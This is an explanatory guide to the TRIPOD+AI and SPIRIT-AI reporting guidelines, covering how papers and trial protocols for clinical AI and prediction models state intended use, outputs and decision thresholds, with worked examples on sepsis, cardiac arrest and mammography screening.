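# TRIPOD+AI and SPIRIT-AI: reporting what a clinical AI system is for and how its outputs should be acted on

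## What the two guidelines are and which one a study needs

TRIPOD+AI and SPIRIT-AI are reporting guidelines for medical research that involves artificial intelligence. A reporting guideline is a checklist of the minimum that a study report or protocol must state, and it does not prescribe how to do the study. TRIPOD+AI (2024) applies to papers about clinical prediction models, which are formulas or algorithms that estimate a person's probability of having a condition now (diagnostic models) or of a later outcome (prognostic models). SPIRIT-AI (2020) applies to the protocols of clinical trials that test an AI system on patients. A protocol sets out, before the trial starts, why investigators are running it and how.

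Both guidelines address a common failure to report a model's intended use (what it is for, in which patients, at which point of care, and who is to use it) and the action that should follow each result. For example, a paper may report that a model predicts kidney injury accurately without saying whether it belongs in the emergency department or on the ward, or whether a nurse or a kidney specialist should look at the score. The paper may also not explain whether a score of 35% calls for another blood test, a change of drugs, or nothing.

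Some clinical prediction models are well known, such as the Framingham score for cardiovascular disease and FRAX for fractures, but thousands are developed each year, according to *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024). The paper cites at least 731 prediction model studies on covid-19 in the first 12 months of the pandemic. Several models often exist for the same outcome in the same kind of patient, and a hospital can choose between them only if the papers explain what each one is for.

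### What "accurate" can mean

A system's output is whatever it gives its user, such as a probability, a class ("malignant", for example), an alarm or a recommended action. To act on a probability, somebody has to choose a decision threshold, the value at or above which a stated action follows. In an invented example, a model with a threshold of 20% is used on 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have the condition.

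| | Has the condition | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of 20% or more | 80 | 180 | 260 |
| Score below 20% | 20 | 720 | 740 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the model flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the model does not flag, here 720 of 900, also 80%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the condition, here 80 of 260, so a clinician who acts on every flag will be right about 31% of the time.

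The model classifies 800 of the 1,000 patients correctly. A rule that flagged nobody would classify 900 correctly but would be useless, which is one reason to distrust the word "accurate" on its own.

Positive predictive value also depends on who the patients are. If a screening clinic adopts the same model and only 20 in 1,000 of its patients have the condition, the same sensitivity and specificity mean that the model flags 16 people who have it and 196 who do not. The positive predictive value falls below 8%. Readers therefore cannot interpret a flag if the paper does not say who the intended patients are.

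Moving the threshold changes the figures again. If 120 of the original patients score 40% or more, and 60 of them have the condition, a 40% threshold lowers sensitivity to 60% and raises positive predictive value to 50%. Which threshold is better depends on the action that follows, because a false alarm does little harm if it leads to a repeat blood test but a great deal if it leads to surgery.

Net benefit measures this trade-off by subtracting false positives, weighted by the odds of the decision threshold, from true positives and dividing by the number of people assessed. A threshold of 20% has odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25, so four false positives cancel out one true positive. For the table above, net benefit is (80 − 0.25 × 180) / 1,000 = 0.035. Flagging everyone gives (100 − 0.25 × 900) / 1,000 = −0.125, and flagging nobody gives zero. By this measure the model is worth having, although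 flagging nobody was more accurate.

Discrimination is how well the predictions separate people with the outcome from people without it. Papers usually report it as the c statistic, also known as the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen person with the outcome has a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen person without it. Calibration is how closely the predicted probabilities match the observed frequencies. If the model is well calibrated, about 20 in 100 patients with a predicted probability of 20% will have the outcome.

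A model can have good discrimination but poor calibration, which leads to worse decisions when people use a threshold. If every probability in the example were half its proper value, patients would still be ranked in the same order, so the c statistic would not change. But a patient who should score 40% would score 20%, and the 20% threshold would flag 120 people instead of 260. It would miss 40 of the 100 people who have the condition, up from 20.

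### How TRIPOD+AI came about

The first TRIPOD statement (Transparent Reporting of a multivariable prediction model for Individual Prognosis Or Diagnosis) appeared in 2015 with 37 items. Its developers had mainly regression in mind, because most researchers then used it to build models. Regression normally produces an equation that a reader can copy, but other machine learning methods usually do not. Collins and colleagues point out that sometimes even the predictors are unclear.

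TRIPOD+AI replaces the 2015 TRIPOD checklist outright. Despite its name, it covers both regression and machine learning, so a paper about an ordinary regression score still needs it.

A steering group began with 65 candidate items, drawn from TRIPOD 2015, related checklists (including SPIRIT-AI) and reviews of published models. It then ran a Delphi survey, in which participants rate each item separately, see how the whole group voted, and rate again. The first round, in spring 2021, had 170 respondents, and the second had 200 the following winter. Items needed 70% of respondents to rate them desirable or essential. Patient and public involvement reached 69% in the second round, but the steering group kept it for discussion, and it is now item 19. In July 2022, 28 people attended an online consensus meeting, where 17 items that were new, reworded or still in doubt were put to a vote. The final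 checklist has 27 items, some with several parts, for a total of 52 subitems.

TRIPOD+AI is supposed to help people at the bedside, but it probably reflects what people who build and appraise models want to read more than what people who act on the scores want to read. In the second round, 78 of the panel's respondents named statistics or data science as their field, 72 named AI or machine learning, and 49 named clinical work, though they could name more than one. Three were patient representatives. About 70% of respondents came from the UK, the US, the Netherlands or Canada.

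Each item's label shows whether it applies to studies that develop a model, studies that evaluate one, or both. TRIPOD+AI uses "evaluation" instead of "validation", the word in most older papers, because Collins and colleagues hold that "there is no such thing as a validated prediction model", and because "validation data" in machine learning can also mean the data used to tune a model rather than test it.

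### How SPIRIT-AI came about

SPIRIT (Standard Protocol Items: Recommendations for Interventional Trials) dates from 2013 and covers trial protocols in general. SPIRIT-AI, which Cruz Rivera, Liu and colleagues (2020) presented in *Guidelines for clinical trial protocols for interventions involving artificial intelligence*, extends it with 15 items for authors to address in addition to the general list. Twelve are new, and three elaborate on existing SPIRIT items.

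These protocols cover AI interventions, meaning health interventions that rely on an AI component to serve their purpose. The category is broader than prediction models and includes, for example, closed-loop systems that adjust a drug infusion by themselves.

SPIRIT-AI's developers had few examples to draw on. In May 2019 they searched the US trial registry and found 316 registered AI trials, of which 62 were complete and seven had published results. They knew of no published protocols for AI trials. They acknowledge that real examples do not always support their decisions, and say they wanted to address poor protocols as early as possible. Their search also missed trials filed under older names such as "expert systems" and "clinical decision support systems", although those technologies carry similar risks.

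The SPIRIT-AI group drew up 26 candidate items from the literature and expert advice. Participants in a two-round Delphi survey, 103 in the first round and 91 in the second, proposed 12 more. In January 2020, 31 people met in Birmingham for two days to vote on the items, with an 80% majority needed for inclusion. An item on poor-quality or missing input data first got 73%, then passed with 97% after the group reworded it. The group also discussed systems that keep learning after deployment, but left them out because it knew of no tangible examples in healthcare.

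Journal editors who took part reported that manuscripts often omitted the algorithm's version, its inputs and outputs, the expertise of its users, and the procedure for acting on its recommendations. Of the two guidelines, only SPIRIT-AI has an item devoted to that procedure.

### Choosing by the stage of the study

| What the authors are writing | Guideline |
|---|---|
| A paper that develops or evaluates a prediction model | TRIPOD+AI |
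| The protocol of a trial of an AI intervention | SPIRIT-AI, with the general SPIRIT checklist |
| The report of that trial once it is over | CONSORT-AI, with the general CONSORT checklist |
| An early, small-scale clinical evaluation of AI decision support, including safety and human factors | DECIDE-AI |
| A study of the diagnostic accuracy of an AI-based test | STARD-AI |
| A study that uses a large language model | TRIPOD-LLM |

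The same system can need different guidelines at different stages. A team that trains a model on old hospital records and tests it on records from another hospital reports the study using TRIPOD+AI. This is not a trial, however many patients the records cover, because no patient's care has changed. If the team then tests the model on one ward to see whether staff can use it safely, DECIDE-AI applies. A randomised comparison of wards with and without the model needs a SPIRIT-AI protocol beforehand and a CONSORT-AI report afterwards.

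CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials) is the counterpart of SPIRIT for finished trials. *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*, by Liu and colleagues, presents CONSORT-AI, which adds 14 items to CONSORT. It was developed alongside SPIRIT-AI, through the same survey and meeting. The two overlap heavily by design, so a team that has written a full SPIRIT-AI protocol has already done much of the work for the trial report.

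The border between TRIPOD+AI and STARD-AI is less obvious, since a diagnostic prediction model is also a kind of test. A reasonable rule is to choose by what the paper estimates. TRIPOD+AI applies if the paper is about how a model turns predictors into a probability and how good those probabilities are. STARD-AI is a closer fit if the paper takes a finished AI test and counts how often its result agrees with a reference diagnosis. STARD-AI was still in preparation when TRIPOD+AI came out.

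TRIPOD-LLM (2025) was developed because TRIPOD+AI is aimed mainly at non-generative models. The EQUATOR Network's *TRIPOD + AI statement* page lists TRIPOD-LLM among the specialised versions of TRIPOD. The remaining gap is protocols for prediction model studies that are not trials. TRIPOD-P is meant to fill it, but the EQUATOR Network's *Reporting guidelines under development for other study designs* still lists it as unfinished, four years after its registration in 2022.

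### Why a complete checklist is not a mark of quality

The guidelines' developers reject using the number of ticked items as a grade. Complete reporting lets a reader see a study's weaknesses but does not remove them. For example, a paper can satisfy the relevant items by stating frankly that its model was tested on 40 patients from the hospital where it was built, but the test will still be a poor one.

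Reviewers judge the quality of prediction models with a separate tool, PROBAST+AI (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025). It has 16 questions on the quality and applicability of a model's development, and 18 on the risk of bias and applicability of its evaluation. Applicability means whether the study fits the patients and the use that the reviewer has in mind. Both sets of questions cover the participants and data sources, the predictors, the outcome and the analysis. Reviewers can answer them only when the paper contains the facts, so in practice they use TRIPOD+AI first, to see what is missing, and then PROBAST+AI. PROBAST+AI does not cover randomised trials, which need their own assessment of bias.

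### Where the guidelines stand in late 2026

SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI extend checklists that are now out of date. The merged SPIRIT and CONSORT groups replaced both checklists in April 2025. *SPIRIT 2025 statement* (Chan, Boutron and colleagues, 2025) replaces the 2013 list with 34 items, and *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) replaces the 2010 list with 30. Both have a new section on open science and a new item on patient and public involvement.

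Two smaller changes are also relevant to AI trials. The SPIRIT item on interventions now covers who will administer the intervention and where readers can find any manual for it, so it is an obvious place to cite the AI system's instructions. CONSORT has a new item, 24a, on how the intervention was delivered. In an AI trial, this should include whether clinicians responded to each output as the protocol specified.

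Neither update changes the AI items. Chan and colleagues, who cite SPIRIT-AI among the existing extensions, recommend that authors keep using the current version of any relevant extension until its developers have aligned it with the new list. Hopewell and colleagues give the same advice for CONSORT. A protocol written today therefore has to meet SPIRIT 2025 plus the 15 AI items of 2020, which are still numbered according to the list that SPIRIT 2025 replaced. Comparing the old and new lists gives these matches.

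| SPIRIT-AI items | Subject in SPIRIT 2013 | Place in SPIRIT 2025 | What the old number means in SPIRIT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (i), (ii) | Title | 1a | Title and summary |
| 6a (i), (ii) | Background | 9a | Data sharing |
| 9 | Study setting | 13 | Background |
| 10 (i), (ii) | Eligibility | 14 | Objectives |
| 11a (i) to (vi) | Interventions | 15a | Patient and public involvement |
| 22 | Harms | 17 | Concealment of the allocation sequence |
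| 29 | Access to data | 26 | Trial monitoring |

The item on what clinicians do with the output, 11a (vi), now belongs under 15a, and a reviewer who looks up item 11 in the current list will find patient involvement. It is safest to keep the SPIRIT-AI numbers and give the full label, "SPIRIT-AI 11a (vi)", every time. Item 29 is harder to place because Chan and colleagues merged the old item on access to data into data management, but the AI item is about access to the system and its code. It would fit better under the new item 6, which covers the sharing of data, code and other materials.

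The two extensions may be revised. In *Improving the completeness and transparency of protocols and reports of randomized trials*, Moher, Boutron and colleagues wrote on behalf of the merged group that it planned to contact the developers of extensions about updating them. They also want fewer extensions, and cite an audit that found 262 reporting guidelines in the EQUATOR library. Some work has gone ahead. Baba, Smith and colleagues published an extension for trials in children, *SPIRIT-Children and Adolescents (SPIRIT-C) 2026 extension statement*, in February 2026.

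There is no public sign that SPIRIT-AI or CONSORT-AI is being revised. The EQUATOR Network's *Reporting guidelines under development for clinical trials protocols* has entries as recent as June 2026 but none for SPIRIT-AI, and its *Reporting guidelines under development for clinical trials* has none for CONSORT-AI. This is weak evidence, because the protocol register still lists the update of SPIRIT itself as pending more than a year after it was published, so a revision could easily be under way without being listed.

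It is unclear whether the explanation paper for TRIPOD+AI has been published. Guidelines of this kind usually come with a long paper that gives the reasoning behind each item and published examples of good reporting. Collins and colleagues announced in 2024 that they were producing one. The EQUATOR Network page directs authors to the 2015 explanation paper until the new one is available, but that page dates from January 2025, and the new paper may have appeared since. Authors can also use an expanded checklist, published as a supplement to TRIPOD+AI, which gives a brief rationale and guidance for each item. The 2015 paper is still useful for the many items that have barely changed, but it has no examples for the new ones, such as item 14 on fairness.

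## Stating the intended use

TRIPOD+AI and SPIRIT-AI both require authors to state the intended use near the start, before they describe any methods. The requirement is in items 3a and 3b of TRIPOD+AI, which apply both to papers that develop a model and to papers that evaluate one, and in items 1 (ii), 6a (i) and 6a (ii) of SPIRIT-AI.

### What the items require

Under TRIPOD+AI item 3a, authors explain the healthcare context, including whether the model is diagnostic or prognostic, and why they developed or evaluated it. *TRIPOD+AI Expanded Checklist (Explanation & Elaboration Light)* (2024), the supplement with guidance on each item, adds that they should describe the healthcare setting where the model is needed. Authors must justify building a new model where one already exists.

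Item 3b covers the target population, the users and the model's purpose within the care pathway, which is the planned sequence of tests, decisions and treatments for a health problem. The supplement's guidance has four parts:

- the target population, such as people of a certain age, in a certain country or with a certain disease
- the decision that the model supports, such as referral for more tests, hospital admission, triage, starting a treatment or changing a lifestyle
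- the point in the care pathway at which someone uses the model
- the users, who may be health professionals, patients or the public

SPIRIT-AI 6a (i) is worded similarly to TRIPOD+AI 3b, but its guidance does not list decisions, so protocol authors can use the list from 3b. The guidance also does not mention the target population, which a trial protocol gives under its eligibility criteria. Item 6a (i) adds the system's role in the decision, for example whether it replaces or informs a clinician's judgement.

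Item 1 (ii) of SPIRIT-AI puts the purpose and the disease in the protocol's title or abstract. Cruz Rivera and colleagues explain that a system may have several uses, or its use may change over time, so the protocol should record the use at the time of the trial. TRIPOD+AI is weaker here because its title item covers the population and the outcome, and its abstract checklist covers the healthcare context, but neither includes the decision or the user. An abstract can therefore meet every requirement without telling readers who should use the model or what for, a gap that one extra sentence would fix.

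Item 6a (ii) covers earlier evidence for the system, published or unpublished. If there is none, the protocol should state that.

### Replacing, augmenting or adjudicating a decision

Cruz Rivera and colleagues note that the same AI system could replace, augment or adjudicate parts of a clinical decision. They do not define these words, so a protocol needs to define them. On an ordinary reading, a system replaces a decision if its output takes the place of a person's judgement, and augments it if a person considers the output when deciding. A system adjudicates if it settles a disagreement, for example between two radiologists.

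An AI system meant to replace a person needs different evidence from one meant to assist clinicians. If it replaces a person, researchers have to compare it with that person, including on cases that only the person would have caught. If it assists clinicians, researchers have to compare clinicians who use it with clinicians who don't. The software's accuracy alone is not enough, because clinicians may ignore a correct output or follow a wrong one.

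An AI system that adjudicates between readers has to be accurate on the cases they disagree on, which are usually the hard ones. Suppose two readers disagree on 50 of 1,000 scans, and the system is right on 930 of the 1,000 but only 28 of the disputed 50. Its accuracy is 93% overall but 56% on the scans it would adjudicate.

In the UK, two people normally read each mammogram. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) assessed 17 ways of using one AI system with 10,889 women at a service in Aberdeen. Three of them show how far the results can differ from those of routine reading.

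| Use of the AI system | Cancers found | Women recalled for tests | Reading workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra reader: people review cases that the AI flags and routine reading did not recall | 11 more | up 11.3% | up 6% |
| Triage: the AI takes the second reader's place whenever it agrees with the first | 1 fewer | down 5.8% | down 44% |
| Triage of negatives: the same, but only when both see no need for recall | no change | down 12.2% | down 37% |

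A hospital would expect more work if it read only the first row, and much less if it read only the second. The three uses also had different thresholds, so the AI's role is not the only cause of the differences. Only the AI's use as an extra reader was tested live. The researchers simulated both kinds of triage, so they could not observe how people read mammograms when they know an AI system is the second reader. None of the 17 had the AI settle a disagreement between two people, so the study provides no evidence on adjudication.

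Even "replaces one of the two readers" can be too vague, because it doesn't specify which reader. In the screening programme behind *AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms*, second readers were more experienced than first readers and detected more cancers. This is a reason to expect fewer detected cancers if the AI replaces the second reader rather than the first, even at the same threshold.

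Research on diagnostic tests has terms for where a test fits among other tests. *Targeted test evaluation*, a framework for designing accuracy studies, distinguishes a triage test (which determines who gets the existing test), an add-on (which follows the existing test), a replacement, and a new test that creates its own pathway. For add-ons, authors should also state how the results combine. *Addressing the need for economic modelling* describes an "OR" rule, under which one positive result is enough, and an "AND" rule, under which every result must be positive. The OR rule detects more disease but produces more false positives.

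### Matching earlier evidence to the planned use

Under item 6a (ii), authors should consider whether the earlier evidence came from a similar use, setting and population. Sperrin, Riley and colleagues (2022) argue in *Targeted validation* that a model should be called "valid" only for the populations and settings in which it has been tested. Their example is T-MACS, a model that estimates the probability of a heart attack in people who arrive at an emergency department with chest pain. Researchers developed it at one hospital in Manchester and validated it at others in the city. This is good evidence for using it in Manchester but has limited value for London. A later validation in Australia and New Zealand has little value for either city, though it would be very useful to a hospital in Sydney.

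A model's performance varies between settings because their patient populations differ in their characteristics, in how common the outcome is, and in how strongly each predictor is related to it. *Targeted Development and Validation of Clinical Prediction Models in Secondary Care Settings* cites a model from specialist (tertiary) hospitals that researchers applied in general (secondary) hospitals. Patients in the general hospitals were older and had more risk factors, but fewer had the outcome, and the model severely overestimated their risk.

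Sperrin and colleagues consider a careful internal validation enough, without data from another hospital, if the development data are plentiful and already represent the intended patients. Where the data do not fully match the intended use, they recommend describing the difference, which they call a validation gap. Some gap in time always remains, because a hospital starts using a model after the validation. The data may also have been collected for another purpose. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* recommends reporting that purpose and the consequences of any mismatch. Data from a clinical trial, for instance, reflect who was eligible for the trial.

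The users in a system's supporting evidence also have to match its intended users. MHRA's *Crafting an intended purpose* (2023), guidance from the UK regulator of medicines and medical devices, gives the illustrative case of software that helps general practitioners (GPs) detect gall bladder cancer on ultrasound. The test images came from specialist radiographers at a single centre of excellence, and nobody had checked whether GPs could use the software. The manufacturer had to run a study with GPs and narrow the age range, which delayed authorisation by two years.

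### Rewriting a vague statement

Suppose that a paper describes its model as a tool "to support clinicians in managing sepsis", a life-threatening reaction to infection. A reader cannot infer any of the following:

- What the model does. *Transforming sepsis management* treats early detection, sorting patients into subtypes and targeting treatment as separate uses of AI.
- Which decision it supports. An early warning alone could lead to antibiotics, fluids, closer monitoring or review by a senior doctor, all of which appear in *Artificial intelligence in acute and critical care*.
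- Whether the patients are adults or children, where they are, and whether they already have sepsis.
- Whether the user is a triage nurse, a ward doctor or an intensive care specialist.
- When the user consults it, such as on arrival or after blood tests.
- Whether it replaces an existing warning score or adds to it.

The statement could still pass a lenient check. *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* lists yes/no questions for assessing trial reports, including whether the report states the intended user, and "clinicians" might well be enough for a yes.

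A first revision could be "to predict sepsis in hospital patients". This makes the model prognostic, but there is still no user and no decision. "To warn ward nurses that an adult may develop sepsis within 12 hours" is better, although it leaves open what the nurse should do with the warning. A full version might read:

> This model is for adults on general medical and surgical wards who are not already being treated for sepsis. Each time a nurse records vital signs, the model estimates the patient's probability of developing sepsis in the next 12 hours. The nurse uses the estimate to decide whether to call the duty doctor to the bedside, and the doctor decides on tests and treatment. The model supplements the ward's early warning score, which is not specific to sepsis, and the nurse can call the doctor regardless of the estimate. The model is not for use in intensive care or for choosing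 antibiotics.

A trial protocol would also need a sentence or two on earlier evidence: "We evaluated the model on past records from four hospitals with similar wards. Nobody has yet tested it with nurses during routine care."

| Element | Item | Where the new version covers it |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic or prognostic | TRIPOD+AI 3a | Sepsis in the next 12 hours |
| Setting | TRIPOD+AI 3a | General medical and surgical wards |
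| Reason for a new model | TRIPOD+AI 3a | The existing score does not single out sepsis |
| Target population | TRIPOD+AI 3b | Adults not already receiving treatment for sepsis |
| Decision | TRIPOD+AI 3b | Whether to call the duty doctor |
| Point in the pathway | TRIPOD+AI 3b, SPIRIT-AI 6a (i) | Each time a nurse records vital signs |
| User | TRIPOD+AI 3b, SPIRIT-AI 6a (i) | The ward nurse |
| Role | SPIRIT-AI 6a (i) | Augments the nurse's decision and supplements the score |
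| Earlier evidence | SPIRIT-AI 6a (ii) | Past records from four hospitals, no test in routine care |

For item 1 (ii), the protocol's title could be "Machine learning to prompt bedside review for sepsis on general wards: protocol for a randomised trial".

### A published example

*Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents the protocol of a trial at four South Korean hospitals. The trial's software, DeepCARS, uses four vital signs to estimate a patient's risk of cardiac arrest within 24 hours. Kim, Kim and colleagues describe it as a "stand-alone clinical decision-support tool in routine general-ward care".

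The setting is clear, and the title gives the task and the patients, which is enough for item 1 (ii). But the description omits the user and the decision. Kim and colleagues use "stand-alone" to mean that the trial tests the software without extra staff or new workflows. A reader could easily take it to mean that the software acts without a clinician.

The rest of the protocol fills most of the gaps. The patients are adults aged 19 or over. The software replaces the wards' conventional early warning scores, and a rapid response team reviews the patient after each alert. DeepCARS therefore replaces another tool but augments a human decision, and using only one of those words would be misleading. The protocol also describes earlier evidence well, covering retrospective studies, a prospective observational study and a non-randomised trial that linked the software to a 35% reduction in hospital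 deaths. It acknowledges that such models often perform worse at new sites.

The stated use is still weak on which decision the alert should inform. After an alert, staff are "recommended to reassess care", but nobody has to respond, and the possible interventions range from a telephone consultation to intubation. This may be deliberate, since the trial is meant to reflect routine practice and leave doctors their discretion. Even so, a hospital that wanted to copy the intervention would not know which decision the alert was supposed to change.

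The intended use also determines the main analysis. Because the software is meant to find high-risk patients, Kim and colleagues will compare outcomes mainly among those who exceed the alert threshold at least once, an expected 7,002 of about 72,695.

### Common failures

Many weak statements of intended use name a disease but not the decision the system is meant to inform. For example, "to identify people at risk of diabetes" could lead to a blood test, dietary advice or a drug. The statement should make clear what the user would do differently for a patient with a high result than for one with a low result.

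A sentence such as "the score will be used to guide treatment" does not say who will use the score, an omission that is easy to overlook because the sentence sounds complete. The MHRA guidance shows why the user matters with the example of software that detects diabetic eye disease. A community optometrist would use it to decide on referral, while a hospital specialist would use it to decide on treatment. They have different training and equipment, and evidence from one does not automatically apply to the other.

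A prediction can also arrive too late to act on. If a sepsis model's predictors include an order for antibiotics, a doctor has already suspected infection by the time the model can flag it. Item 9b of TRIPOD+AI helps to expose this problem by requiring authors to report when they measured each predictor. The supplement specifies that predictors should be measured no later than the moment of use.

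The study population can similarly limit the uses of a score. *Development and temporal validation of SCRAPS scoring tool to predict poor prognosis* concerns patients with Gram-negative sepsis (caused by one broad class of bacteria) who went to intensive care or a high-dependency unit within 24 hours of admission. The study excluded patients without microbiological data from the first 48 hours. Doctors usually need a laboratory culture to confirm the infection, which can take a day or more. A score for these patients may help with later treatment, but it would often come too late for the decision to send them to intensive care.

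### When the registered purpose is different

A manufacturer that sells a model as a medical device also has to define the model's intended purpose for the regulator, which in the UK is the MHRA. UK law defines intended purpose as the use described in the manufacturer's labelling, instructions and promotional material. The MHRA expects this description to cover what the device does, the patients, the users and the environment. If the manufacturer does not specify the patients, the MHRA assumes the widest possible population, and the evidence has to cover that whole population.

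The use described in an academic paper can differ from a product's registered purpose, because publication does not by itself change the registration. Researchers may publish a model years before anyone sells it, or test a product in patients for whom the manufacturer never registered it. They may also test it in a different role. According to MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop*, which reports on a workshop in February 2026 and is not official policy, greater autonomy or more influence on clinical decisions may amount to a new intended purpose and put the device in a different risk class. A trial in which a product replaces a reader may therefore go beyond a registration for assisting one.

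Registered statements of intended use are often poor. *How AI should be used in radiology* (van Leeuwen, Hedderich and colleagues, 2024) examined the statements for 139 AI products on the European market. Only seven covered all six elements assessed, and only 29 specified the patient population. In 13, a disclaimer contradicted the product's claims. For example, one product listed suspected findings on chest X-rays, but its disclaimer ruled out using it for diagnosis or to help decide on patient management.

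Collins and colleagues say that having regulators check manufacturers' submissions against TRIPOD+AI could help align the reported use with the registered purpose. They do not elaborate, but if a paper evaluates a model with specialists and the manufacturer registers it for GPs, the published accuracy figures do not support the product that hospitals can buy.

However, neither guideline has a checklist item on alignment with the registered purpose or requires authors to quote it. The closest requirement, in the guidance on SPIRIT-AI 11a (i), is that a protocol should give a regulatory reference, such as a unique device identifier, where one is available. That reference may not help a reader find the registered purpose, because manufacturers rarely publish these statements, as van Leeuwen and colleagues found. Authors who study a marketed product should therefore quote its registered purpose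 in full and note where their study departs from it.

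## Reporting the output and justifying the threshold

A statement of intended use names a decision, such as whether a nurse should call a doctor to the bedside, but most models output a probability. Authors therefore also have to report what that probability means and the value at which the decision changes. TRIPOD+AI covers this mainly in item 15. Items 12e, 12g, 13 and 23a matter too, because a threshold is of little use if the probabilities behind it are wrong or if readers cannot see how the model performs at that threshold.

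### What item 15 requires

Item 15 covers the type of output, the rationale for any classification, and how the authors identified the thresholds. The guidance in *TRIPOD+AI Expanded Checklist (Explanation & Elaboration Light)* goes further. Authors should report:

- whether the model gives a probability or sorts patients into classes, such as low and high risk
- the thresholds, for example the range of probabilities that defines each group
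- the source of each threshold, which may be the literature, a clinical guideline, a statistical method or an ad hoc choice
- why the groups make sense in the care pathway, and how they inform clinical decisions
- how they calculated any uncertainty interval around an individual prediction

An ad hoc threshold meets the reporting requirement if authors disclose how they chose it. If they chose 30% because it looked reasonable, they can say so, and readers can then give the threshold less weight.

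The examples below come from *Transparent Reporting of a multivariable prediction model for Individual Prognosis Or Diagnosis* (Moons, Altman and colleagues, 2015), which explains the original TRIPOD checklist.

| What the model predicts | Groups | Source of the thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiovascular disease within 10 years | High risk at 20% or more | Guideline from NICE, which issues clinical guidance in England |
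| Death after injury | Under 6%, 6–20%, 21–50%, over 50% | Feedback from likely users, and earlier publications |
| Heart failure | Ruled in or ruled out | Rates of wrong diagnosis that the authors judged clinically acceptable |
| Survival without an event | Three groups of equal size | Thirds of the score's distribution |
| Blood transfusion in head and neck cancer surgery | Up to 15%, 15–24%, 25% or more | None in the passage quoted |

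Splitting patients into thirds guarantees that a third of them are labelled "high risk", however well or ill they are. In the study that did this, 89% of the low-risk group and 83% of the intermediate group were event-free after 10 years, and the confidence intervals overlapped almost completely. A doctor would probably have little reason to treat the two groups differently.

Even well-chosen risk groups discard information. With a threshold of 20%, patients at 19% and 21% get different labels, while patients at 21% and 90% get the same one. Moons and colleagues therefore want papers to let readers calculate each person's own risk, whether or not the papers also define risk groups. They also consider a label such as "intermediate risk" uninformative without the actual risk in that group. They cite a review of 47 cancer models in which 36 papers created risk groups, and 17 of those did not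 clearly explain how.

Item 15 links groups to decisions only in its supplement, not in the main checklist that most authors fill in. A paper can therefore satisfy the main wording with "high risk means 30% or more, the value that maximised sensitivity plus specificity" without explaining what happens to a high-risk patient. A reviewer who wants that explanation should cite the supplement.

Item 15 also applies only to papers that develop a model. If a hospital tests a published model at a threshold of 30% when the developers recommended 20%, the main checklist does not require the hospital's researchers to explain why. The guidance on item 12g, which covers how evaluators calculated the predictions, partly fills this gap. Under that guidance, evaluators should report how and why they created any risk groups that the developers did not specify. But if the hospital keeps the 20% threshold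 and attaches a different action to it, neither item clearly applies. Evaluators would do well to follow item 15 anyway.

SPIRIT-AI does not have this gap for trials, because items 11a (v) and (vi), on the output and its use, apply to every protocol.

### What changed from TRIPOD 2015

*Transparent reporting of a multivariable prediction model for individual prognosis or diagnosis* (Collins, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015) presented the original checklist, which had three items on groups and use.

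| TRIPOD 2015 | Papers covered | Nearest match in TRIPOD+AI | Papers covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11: how the authors created risk groups | Development and evaluation | 15: output, rationale and thresholds | Development |
| 15b: how to use the model | Development | 22: the full model, so that others can make predictions | Development |
| 20: potential clinical use, and implications for research | Development and evaluation | 3b: intended purpose and users; 27c: next steps for research | Development and evaluation |

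Item 11 was a single line about risk groups. Item 15 also covers the output itself and the reasons for a threshold but, unlike item 11, does not apply to evaluation papers.

The 2015 explanation paper interprets item 15b as asking how to calculate a predicted risk from a patient's age, blood pressure and other predictors, using an equation, a score chart or a web calculator. The item never covered what a clinician should do with the result, although it looks as if it does. TRIPOD+AI keeps the explanation of the calculation under item 22, so removing 15b took away nothing about clinical action.

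The main loss is in item 20. Moons and colleagues say a discussion of clinical use could cover whether the aim is to confirm or exclude a disease, which cut-offs suit each aim, and what the consequences might be, such as further tests or false positives. One of their examples is an influenza score with two thresholds that a reader can act on. Below 10% the doctor neither tests nor treats, between 10% and 50% the doctor does a rapid test, and above 50% the doctor treats without testing.

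TRIPOD+AI moves clinical use to item 3b, in the introduction. This is partly an improvement, because the 2015 checklist had no item on the model's purpose and users. However, authors write introductions without reference to their results, and the cut-off that a model can support depends on those results. The discussion now includes item 27c, with guidance on whether the model needs more evaluation or is ready for trials or routine use. An evaluation paper could comply with both items without recommending a cut-off or ruling one out. Authors can close this gap by following the 2015 advice on item 20.

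### How harms and benefits set a threshold

Suppose that a patient has a probability *p* of having a condition. If the patient has it, acting brings a benefit *B* compared with not acting. If the patient does not have it, acting does harm *H*. On average, acting gains *pB* and costs (1 − *p*)*H*, so it is worthwhile when

*pB* > (1 − *p*)*H*

which is the same as

*p* > *H* / (*H* + *B*).

The right-hand side is the decision threshold, *t*. It depends only on the ratio of harm to benefit, because its odds, *t* / (1 − *t*), equal *H* / *B*. A clinician can therefore set the threshold by deciding how many patients they would treat needlessly to treat one who needs it.

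| Needless actions accepted per correct one | Threshold |
|---|---|
| 99 | 1% |
| 19 | 5% |
| 9 | 10% |
| 4 | 20% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 1 for every 4 correct ones | 80% |

Pauker and Kassirer set out this kind of reasoning for doctors in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues give a fuller example in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* (2019). They use ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery whether an ovarian tumour is malignant, and measure harm as the percentage of patients who die or become severely ill. Their estimates are 95% for women whose cancer the model misses, 15% for women whose cancer it finds, and 5% for women who have surgery for a benign tumour. They set the harm of correctly leaving a benign tumour alone at zero, because the ultrasound is very safe.

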